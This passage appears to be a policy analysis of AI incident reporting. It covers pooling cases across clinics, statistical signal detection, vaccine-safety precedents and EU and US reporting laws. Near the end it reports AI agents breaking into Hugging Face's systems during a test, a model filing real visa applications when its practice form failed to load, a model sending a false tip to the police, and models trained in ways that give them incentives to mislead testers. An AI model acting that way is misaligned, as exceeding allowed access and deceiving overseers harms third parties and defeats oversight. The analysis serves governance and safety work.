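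The incident reports have other limits. The sources are mostly in English, and slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone would report. One product can generate many incidents, so the entries aren't independent. Every account comes from a journalist, a lawyer, a regulator or a company, and none comes from a child.

### What a single case can show

A case report can reveal a new kind of harm, and how it happens, long before anyone can estimate its rate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists discovering new risks and preventing repeats of the same harm among the main uses of such reports.

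In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues call the detector's error ordinary. It became dangerous because nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. Another school with a similar detector can require someone to confirm alarms without knowing how often the detector raises false ones.

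Cases can also show that a safeguard is in the wrong place. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so no age check or warning aimed at its users' safety could have protected them. In a 2024 case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. One case can't prove how much the chatbot contributed, but it shows why grading one reply at a time may be inadequate, since a relationship can become harmful without any single message breaking a rule.

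The Australian patient's case is useful in the same way. Any clinic with an AI scribe can now check its notes for invented drug use, and a developer with access to millions of notes could write a case definition and count how often it happens, which a single case can't show. But they first have to know which product was involved, and public reports often leave that out. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton explains that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the reports name Meta but not the tool the scammers used.

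## Pooling cases across deployers

If the 400 clinics in the earlier example combined their records, their 40 or so cases a year would be enough to estimate the harm rate to within about a third. News databases don't include how many times a system was used, so the clinics would have to pool their own records, and someone would have to make those records comparable first.

### What a pool needs

The clinics need a shared case definition. If one clinic counts every patient whose sepsis treatment started late and another counts only those who died, the combined total measures neither late treatment nor deaths. Implant registries have had a similar problem. *From Registry to Reality* (Holtzman and Redberg, 2025) discusses a review of 46 European registries for heart and joint implants, which differed so much in quality, outcomes and length of follow-up that researchers had trouble pooling their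 results.

Every clinic must also report its exposure, even if it has had no cases. If only the 38 or so clinics with a case that year joined, the pool would hold 40 cases in 76,000 uses, and the harm rate would appear to be one in 1,900 instead of one in 20,000.

Each record should identify the model and its version. Suppose the error occurs only in version 3.2 of the tool, which handles a tenth of all uses. The 40 cases then come from 80,000 uses, a harm rate of one in 2,000. A pool that ignores versions would still give a rate of one in 20,000, so nobody would have a reason to go back to version 3.1. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology, which found that 44.9% had received new software versions.

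Existing report forms collect different information. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form has fields for a product's serial or batch number and software version, while the OECD's framework focuses more on how and where people used the system. An analyst with one report on each form might not be able to tell whether both concern the same product.

Someone also has to remove duplicates, because the patient, the clinic and the vendor may all report the same missed case. Matching reports is hard without reliable identifiers. Holtzman and Redberg note that US health records and insurance claims still don't consistently record the identifying code of a patient's implant.

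Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether separate injuries with the same cause are one incident or many. The answer depends on the purpose of the count. An analyst who wants the harm rate needs to count all 40 injured patients, but one who wants to know how many defects a vendor has shipped needs to count them as one. A pool could serve both by keeping a record for each patient and linking the records that share a cause. At first, though, nobody knows that the 40 injuries have the same cause. If a clerk merges similar reports too early, the pattern that would have revealed the fault may disappear.

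### Reports without exposure counts

Often nobody knows how many times people have used each system, so an analyst can't calculate a harm rate. Drug regulators have the same problem with reports of side effects, and one of their solutions is the *proportional reporting ratio*. It compares the share of one product's reports that mention a particular problem with the same share for all other products.

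Suppose a pool holds 300 reports on one AI system, and 12 of them describe invented drug allergies. Of 4,000 reports on other systems, 40 describe the same fault. The ratio is

(12/300) / (40/4,000) = 4% / 1% = 4

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) applied this method to reports from Britain's Yellow Card scheme. The EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, uses it to screen its own database. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* gives the usual conditions for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the counts differ from those expected by chance) of at least 4. The example easily meets these conditions, with a chi-squared value of about 21.

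A ratio of 4 means that this fault makes up four times as large a share of the complaints, not that the system is four times as dangerous. That share can change for reasons unrelated to the fault. If users also sent in 900 reports about slow loading, the 12 allergy reports would be 1% of 1,200 and the ratio would fall to 1. Duplicate reports can raise the ratio. If the 12 reports described only five events, removing the seven extra reports would cut the ratio to 1.7, below the threshold.

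Many AI products run on the same underlying model, which creates a problem that is less common with drugs. If the fault is in that model, it will appear just as often in reports on the other products, and the ratio will be close to 1 however dangerous the fault is. The method can therefore help investigators decide where to look, but a low ratio is not evidence of safety.

### Estimates for small sites

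When the pool does include exposure, it can improve each clinic's estimate as well as the network's. A clinic's estimate of one in 2,000 would be unreliable if it came from a single injury, but using the network's average of one in 20,000 would ignore the clinic's own record. *Partial pooling* gives an estimate between the two, which is closer to the clinic's own rate when the clinic has more data.

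The calculation starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the other clinics' records suggest about the harm rate. A Gamma(1, 20,000) prior has an average of one in 20,000 and carries as much weight as one event in 20,000 uses. The analyst adds the clinic's own events and uses to those figures:

estimate = (1 + events) / (20,000 + uses)

For one event in 2,000 uses, this gives 2/22,000, or one in 11,000.

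| Events and uses at the site | Rate from its own record | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 2,000 | 0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 4 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 100 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

The clinic with one event and the large site with 100 have the same observed rate, but pooling barely changes the large site's estimate because that site has so much data of its own. The clinics without events no longer get an estimate of zero.

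With one event in 2,000 uses, there is a 95% probability that the clinic's true rate lies between about one in 91,000 and one in 3,900, if the prior is right. Under this prior, rates vary widely between clinics, and about 5% of clinics have more than three times the average rate. If the clinics were more alike, a Gamma(10, 200,000) prior would be better. It has the same average, but it would put the clinic's estimate at one in 18,400. The pool's own data should determine which prior to use, but 40 cases a year across 400 clinics provide little information about how much the clinics differ.

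The clinics also have to be similar enough to learn from one another. A children's hospital should borrow more information from other children's hospitals than from nursing homes. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) applies the same principle to drug safety by borrowing information between similar side effects.

### Testing while cases arrive

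Testing only at the end of the year would waste the advantage of collecting cases every week. But testing the accumulated data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If a system is harmless and the analyst uses the usual 5% significance level each time, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced tests, 19% after ten, and 25% after 20.

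These figures are still far above 5%, though they rise more slowly than they would if each month's new cases were tested separately, because each look includes all the earlier data. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each of 10 looks would need a threshold of about 1%, and each of 20 looks about 0.75%. Designs that require stronger evidence at early looks divide the risk unevenly, which is called *alpha spending*.

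The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that links vaccination records to later diagnoses, needed a test it could run weekly. Its first method compared the hypothesis of no increase in risk with the hypothesis of an increase of one particular size, chosen in advance. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, explains why this failed. If a vaccine raises the risk by 20% and the test compares only no increase with a doubling, the result will favour no increase. Analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same vaccine depending on the size they had chosen.

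Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved this by letting the data choose the size. The method, *MaxSPRT*, compares the number of cases so far, O, with the number expected from the background rate, E. If O is larger than E, the score is

O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

and otherwise it is zero. The analyst raises an alarm as soon as the score passes a threshold set before monitoring began. For a one-off test at the 5% level, the threshold would be about 1.35. For continuous monitoring until the background rate would have produced 20 cases, it is about 3.6.

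Suppose the clinics have 18 cases when they would expect 10. The score is 2.6, which would be significant in a one-off test but isn't enough here. A few weeks later they have 24 cases and would expect 13. The score is now 3.7, and they raise the alarm. The stricter threshold delays the alarm by those few weeks.

Clinics that pool cases from a sepsis tool can still get biased results. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) examined swine flu vaccinations in 2009 and 2010, using 93 outcomes that the vaccine almost certainly doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe. One common method, which compares vaccinated people with patients from the year before, generally exaggerated the risk, and its errors varied widely in size. Correcting for this bias made more difference than correcting for repeated testing as data accumulated.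 The clinics could run a similar check with outcomes that their tool almost certainly doesn't cause. If the tool appears to cause them, something is wrong with the comparison.

Late reports are another problem. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) points out that sequential methods usually assume that old data won't change. In the self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the average reporting delay was 170 days. With delays that long, the most recent months will nearly always look safer than they were.

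### How a total can hide a faulty clinic

Suppose the tool works well everywhere except at one clinic, where a bad connection to the laboratory system makes it misread test results. Four of that clinic's patients are harmed in 2,000 uses, a rate of one in 500. Across all 400 clinics, those are four cases in 800,000 uses, or one in 200,000. Anyone who saw only the total would conclude that the tool was ten times safer than the one in the original example.

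The faulty clinic is just as hard to detect if the other clinics have the usual rate of one in 20,000. It raises the network's total from about 40 cases to about 44, but chance alone moves that total by about six.

Someone therefore has to check each site separately as well as the pooled total. At the usual rate, a clinic has about one chance in 260,000 of seeing four or more cases in a year. Across 400 clinics, the probability that at least one would do so by chance is only about 0.15%. Investigating every clinic with three or more cases would produce a false alarm about once in 16 years. Investigating every clinic with two or more would produce almost two false alarms a year, which may be acceptable if an investigation starts with a phone call.

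Partial pooling cannot replace this check. The method attributes part of any unusual result to luck, so it estimates the faulty clinic's rate at one in 4,400, almost nine times lower than the rate in the clinic's own record.

The check can miss local faults too. A clinic with five times the usual rate would average only half a case a year, with a 9% chance of two or more in a given year. Site-level checks find severe local faults and pooling finds moderate faults shared by many sites, but both may miss a moderate fault at one small site.

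Combining sites can reverse a result. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its system on old data, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Davis reports that the analysts examined each site's raw data and found that recorded seizures had risen over time, probably because the health plans had become better at collecting data. The newer vaccine was in use during the later years. After the analysts corrected for the trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. An AI tool that arrives together with a better records system could look harmful for the same reason.

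### A harm too rare for the trials

Drug safety monitoring exists largely because trials are too small to find rare side effects. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, is a well-documented example. The United States licensed it in August 1998. In trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer, prompted by it, listed the condition as a possible side effect, and officials watched for it.

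By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception to a national system that accepts reports from anyone. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared them with data from two other sources.

| Source | Vaccinated infants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| National reports | 15 cases after about 1.5 million doses, 12 of them within a week | 14 to 16 cases expected by chance within a week of a dose |
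| Northern California health plan | 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose | 45 per 100,000 in unvaccinated infants |
| Minnesota | 292 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose | No rate given for unvaccinated infants |

None of this was strong evidence. The number of national reports was no higher than chance would produce, and the Californian rate rested on a single case and the Minnesotan rate on three. But CDC knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so 15 reports could mean that many more infants were affected. Most of the cases also occurred in the first week after a dose, whereas coincidental cases should have been spread over later weeks too. Because all three sources suggested a link to the vaccine, CDC recommended postponing its use while it investigated.

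The investigations confirmed that the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that the risk was 20 to 30 times normal in the two weeks after the first dose, with one or two extra cases overall per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. By then, according to Davis, more than 500,000 infants had received it, which implies roughly 50 to 100 extra cases.

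At that rate, the trials should have produced only one or two extra cases among their 10,054 vaccinated infants, so they had little chance of proving the harm. Developers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants*.

The pooled reports led officials to investigate, but they didn't prove anything by themselves. For proof, CDC needed medical records that showed who had been vaccinated and who hadn't. It also helped that the manufacturer knew how many doses it had shipped, hospital records gave a background rate, and an X-ray could confirm each case. An investigator of an AI tool may lack these advantages.

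The Vaccine Safety Datalink now keeps such records ready for more than nine million people. In one case, it found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused twice as many seizures as separate injections given at the same visit. Officials changed their advice for young children as a result.

### What "algorithmovigilance" borrows

In 2021 Embi, a medical informatics researcher, proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* for applying the kind of monitoring used in drug safety to algorithms in healthcare. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) draws on drug safety to recommend repeated evaluation after approval, case reports from anyone who comes into contact with a system, and a common vocabulary like MedDRA, the dictionary of medical terms that drug regulators share. It also recommends a public list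 of each system's known harms, sorted by frequency and severity.

When doctors suspect a drug is causing a symptom, they may stop it to see whether the symptom goes away, or give it again to see whether it returns. Balendran and colleagues' most useful adaptation is to apply this test to AI systems. They recommend running the system again on the same input, and removing or replacing one component at a time, such as the scanner or the software that prepares its images, to find the one responsible. Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, but an investigator can rerun an AI system a thousand times without hurting anyone. These tests work only if the clinic has kept the input and the old version is still available, so every report should include the version number.

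The paper's list of what a report should contain covers the patient, the system, its version and the events that led to the error. It omits how often the clinic uses the system. That is reasonable for a form about one case, but analysts who had only a pool of such forms could calculate reporting ratios and not harm rates. The scheme is also a proposal, and the paper offers no evidence of how well it would work.

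### AI devices in the FDA's database

The United States already pools reports on medical devices, including those that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database from 2010 to 2023, little more than one report per device.

The reports are highly concentrated in a few products. Two account for 594 of them, or 63%: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275). Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their own table account for only 82%.

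That doesn't mean the two products are dangerous, because the database doesn't count how often people use each device, and Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. A heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were of it failing to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients, a fault that could kill someone.

The reports lacked much of the information that would help explain a failure. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Dates and occupations were missing less often in reports on medical devices generally (22% and 13%). Without the location, nobody can run the site-level checks that would find a faulty clinic.

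The categories were also unreliable. The database classed 91% of the events as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. According to the reports, the device was not to blame for either death. One "injury" followed a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst.

Proportional reporting ratios would not make these data comparable. Most reports on the laboratory machine concern misidentified microbes, a failure that a glucose monitor can't have. The ratio for that failure would be enormous, but it would reflect only the devices' different functions. A fair comparison would need several products that do the same job.

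Some faults never appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, since a patient with an 80% chance could still be healthy. The fault appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes, but the FDA's system collects cases one at a time. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance.

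Researchers who want to combine databases from several countries face more obstacles. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) required a separate search for each regulator. The naming system for medical devices has no codes for AI, so the researchers had to pick out the relevant reports partly by hand.

### Sharing counts instead of patient records

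Much pooling can be done without sharing patients' records, because reporting ratios, partial pooling and MaxSPRT all work on counts. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a coordinating centre sends the same program to every site. Each site runs it on its own records, behind its own firewall, and returns only five to ten variables a week, such as how many people received a vaccine and how many of them later had a seizure, by age group and sex. Davis credits much of the system's success to keeping the data this simple and resisting researchers' requests for more.

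Even a count can identify a patient. If a village clinic reports one death of a man in his eighties, the neighbours will know who he was. Health agencies often withhold small counts for this reason, such as those below five. In the 400 clinics, that rule would remove all 40 cases, because hardly any clinic has more than one. The clinics would have to send their small counts to an analyst with a duty of confidentiality, who could publish only the totals. For sensitive case reports, Balendran and colleagues suggest restricted databases, synthetic data, or *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can infer whether a particular person is included. However, enough noise to hide one patient may also hide a harm that affects only a few.

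Rivals could use a vendor's usage count to work out how many customers it has, and a list of its failures by version to find where its product is weak. Vendors can at least calculate totals without revealing their individual figures. Suppose three vendors want to know their combined exposure. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one vendor adds to its count and the other subtracts. An analyst then adds up the three resulting figures. The random numbers cancel out, so the total is correct, but the analyst can't tell how much each vendor contributed.

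This kind of secrecy conflicts with site-level checks. If the analyst can see only the total, the faulty clinic's four injuries are again hidden in an overall rate of one in 200,000. Each clinic would have to compare its own count with a limit supplied by the analyst, and raise the alarm itself if the count reached two or three. Removing duplicates is also harder, because counts alone don't show whether two clinics included the same patient.

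Preparing the data may be a bigger obstacle for small sites than privacy. Davis writes that sites in the Datalink often needed several full-time programmers to turn routine records into usable data. A clinic has no programmers, but a vendor could reduce the work by building the counts into its product, since the software already records how often the clinic uses it and which version is running. The staff would then only have to add the outcomes.

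Somebody would also have to run the pool. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes three candidates: the company that operates the system, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital group, or an outsider such as a government agency or nonprofit. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that combines individual reports on one system to evaluate it. A vendor is the easiest choice because it already hears from all its customers, but, like AECL with the Therac-25, it has the most to lose if the pool reveals problems.

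## Reporting rules and who they leave out

The European Union (EU) and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require some companies to report serious AI incidents to a public authority, even if the companies would rather keep them quiet.

The EU's AI Act places most of its reporting duties on *providers*, the companies that put AI systems on the market. For the tool in the 400 clinics, the provider is the vendor, which may have built it on another company's model. The state laws cover only the developers of *frontier models*, which only a handful of companies make. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

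| Law | Who has the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Duty to combine or publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authority in the country where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | National authorities must notify the European Commission; no duty to publish |
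| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None; monitoring is continuous | None | Nobody; the provider keeps the data | Provider must analyse its own data |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to the police or another suitable authority | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
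| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual public reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency agency and Attorney General; urgent cases go to the police or another suitable authority | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

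In the EU, a *serious incident* is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's *critical safety incident* is much narrower. It means one of four things:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
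- A catastrophe occurs. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion, in a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

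New York has adopted the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

### What is in force

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). BillTrack50 lists the same date for the Illinois law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law's 72-hour period begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) and Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) describe the plans for public summaries in New York and Illinois, but both news reports predate the final laws.

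The position in the EU is harder to determine. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June, according to Forkast.

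But the list of postponed rules in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* doesn't include Articles 72 and 73. Read literally, the Act has required reports of incidents with high-risk systems since 2 August 2026, even though its rules defining a high-risk system have not yet taken effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both articles as applying since August to AI in certain regulated products. A vendor could reasonably argue that it has no duty to report until the rules defining high-risk systems take effect.

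### The 400 clinics under each law

The tool seriously injures about 40 patients a year across the network, and each clinic expects one case a decade. Under California's definition, which New York shares, nobody would have to report any of these injuries. A medical error involves no stolen weights, escape or deception. Counting all 40 injuries as a single incident would not make them reportable, since the threshold is 50. If the network doubled in size, the tool would injure 80 people a year, but neither that number nor any higher one would make the harm reportable, because the tool still would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control. Illinois also limits the duty to frontier developers, so a vendor that builds on somebody else's model would normally have nothing to report there either.

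The state forms would be of little use for counting such cases anyway. California's law requires a report to give the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the model's version or the number of uses, which are both needed to pool reports.

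The EU's definition covers serious injury to a patient, but there is an exception for medical devices, and a tool that advises on diagnosis would probably count as one. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which reproduces the amended law, the AI Act requires providers of such devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries fall under the EU's separate law on medical devices, which has its own reporting system.

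Article 73 would apply in full to some high-risk tools that aren't medical devices, such as software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Suppose 400 call centres used such software, with the same exposure and harm rate as the clinics. Each centre would see one case a decade, and a tired operator or a vague caller could explain the delay as well as the software could. If a centre did suspect the software, Article 26 would require it to inform the provider, though the EU has postponed that duty, among others.

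The provider would then have to report the incident once it had established a reasonable likelihood that the software caused it, and within 15 days. The 15 days can start when the *deployer* becomes aware of the incident, so a provider could miss the deadline before hearing about the case.

Suppose the centres recognise a quarter of the 40 cases and are spread evenly across ten countries. Each national authority would receive one report a year, which would look like an isolated mistake. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the European Commission of every serious incident, so all ten reports should reach it. Mengesha and colleagues are therefore slightly too pessimistic when they warn that EU reports go to different bodies that have no mandate to consolidate or publish them. But the article doesn't require the Commission to compare the reports. The Commission's *Draft Guidance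 Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes them as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but they can serve that purpose only if someone looks for the patterns.

The provider would see the same ten reports but could interpret them better, since it can find out how often people use its software. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform, which comes closer to requiring pooling than any of the other laws. However, it refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the call centres could withhold their outcomes without breaching it.

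If the software runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company may also have a duty to report. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. But a developer can only report incidents it hears about, and here the call centre would have to tell the software's provider, which would then have to tell the developer.

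Reports take a shorter route when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now supervises such systems directly and receives reports on the high-risk ones. One regulator will therefore hold a combined record for the largest services, while reports from small deployments of other companies' products will go to up to 27 national authorities.

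Many tools fall outside these rules altogether. While preparing the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, though that was before chatbots became popular. Chatbot users must now be told that they are talking to a machine, but this requirement doesn't produce incident reports.

### A rise without a reportable event

The laws work even less well for a small rise in a common harm. Without the tool, the clinics would still miss 400 of the 440 sepsis cases they miss each year, so the chance that the tool caused any one miss is 40 in 440, or about 9%. Few people would call that a reasonable likelihood. A provider could investigate every missed case honestly, report none of them, and still comply with Article 73. If it reported all 440 as a precaution, the authorities would receive ten false alarms for every real case.

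Unequal treatment raises a similar problem. The only harms that medical device vendors must still report under Article 73 are breaches of fundamental rights. Discrimination can be such a breach, but individual cases are especially unlikely to reveal it.

A duty to report changes in a rate would work better. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious in themselves. A missed case of sepsis is serious, so this rule may not cover it, but the principle would apply. The manufacturer would still need a background rate and outcomes from enough clinics.

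The AI Act could partly address this without another amendment. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed rules take effect. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how providers should analyse their data. A template with fields for the number of uses, the model version, the background rate and the results for each site would fill much of that gap.

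### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security test without adequate safeguards, and its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California already had a reporting law, but officials there said the incident fell below its threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. That is consistent with the law's text, under which a break-in that injures nobody counts only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or involves a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

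OpenAI notified the EU, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

After the break-in became known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. These companies have large security teams and detailed logs, but they still needed somebody else's case to know what to look for in their own records. That is an argument for sharing reports between companies as well as sending them to a regulator. Clinics could use shared reports in the same way.

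*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. An official who saw one of the applications would have had little reason to suspect an AI system, since people also send in incomplete forms.

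In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay, nearly all of which came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Replacing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72 hours would speed up a report by at most 12 days, so in a case like this a company would save far more time by searching its logs sooner.

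The White House nevertheless concentrated on speed. Its new AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on preserving evidence, investigating causes and reporting. It covers *control incidents*, in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. These count even if nobody outside the company is harmed, so the guidance would have covered events that California's law misses. It would not cover the clinics' tool, which does only what the clinics ask but sometimes makes mistakes.

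A federal law could follow. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House of Representatives introduced in July. The bill includes reporting duties for frontier AI.

### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's brief, published in September, proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible. Developers would also have to plan repairs, with somebody checking that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry. The brief also proposes piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

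With these changes in place in 2026, a developer would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in in California, and other companies would have had a formal way to learn from it. But GovAI's proposals concern frontier developers, so they would still not require anyone to report the clinics' 40 injuries. The clinics would benefit indirectly if an investigation found a fault in a model their vendor uses and the lessons reached companies further down the supply chain.

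Matias and Zhang's proposals would apply more directly to the clinics. In a memo on New York's law, they argue that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to risk. Regulators, they say, should look at how much a system does on its own, where people use it and which tools it can operate. By that standard, a small model that helps choose treatments could count as riskier than a much larger one that writes advertisements. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including organisations that run open-weight models.

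Under a supply-chain rule, each of the 400 clinics would report suspected cases to the vendor, which would combine them with its usage figures and send the result to the model's developer. This would bring the case reports and usage figures together, which none of the current laws does reliably. It would not help a clinic recognise its single case, and it would add duties for organisations that have never had any.

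Matias and Zhang also argue in the memo that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. If so, investigators should not rely on a model's own account of what it did, and logs become more important. This mostly applies to AI agents. For a diagnostic tool, the patient's later test results are better evidence than any explanation the tool could give.

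### Near misses

Near misses are errors that could have caused harm but didn't, for example because a nurse noticed in time. According to Sidhu and colleagues, established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses.

Near misses are useful to a small site mainly because they are more common than injuries. Suppose staff catch 50 similar errors for every patient the tool injures. Near misses then occur once in 400 uses, and a clinic that expected one injury a decade would expect five near misses a year. It would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within about seven months. The network would have 2,000 a year, enough to compare versions of the tool or to find a clinic with an unusually high rate.

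However, near-miss reports are useful only if the near misses resemble the injuries. If staff reliably catch wrong doses but never missed infections, they would learn nothing about infections from 2,000 reports about doses. The count may also rise only because staff have become more alert. And near misses don't help with a small rise in a common harm such as missed diagnoses, because nobody can tell which ones the tool caused or nearly caused.

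### Cost, lawsuits and too many reports

The most obvious objection to wider duties is that small deployers can't afford them. EU policy has been moving away from such duties, and the July 2026 amendment extended simplified paperwork to more medium-sized companies. But the cost depends mainly on what the duty requires. If a report takes ten minutes, a clinic with five near misses a year would spend less than an hour reporting them. The software could fill in the version and the number of uses, and staff would only need to describe what went wrong. A duty to investigate each case would be far more expensive and would make little sense for a clinic that can't inspect the model. Matias and Zhang similarly recommend shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

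Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. As Hoefer points out, a candid report describes what failed and what the company knew at the time, which is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Hospitals that avoid monitoring their AI may have the same worry.

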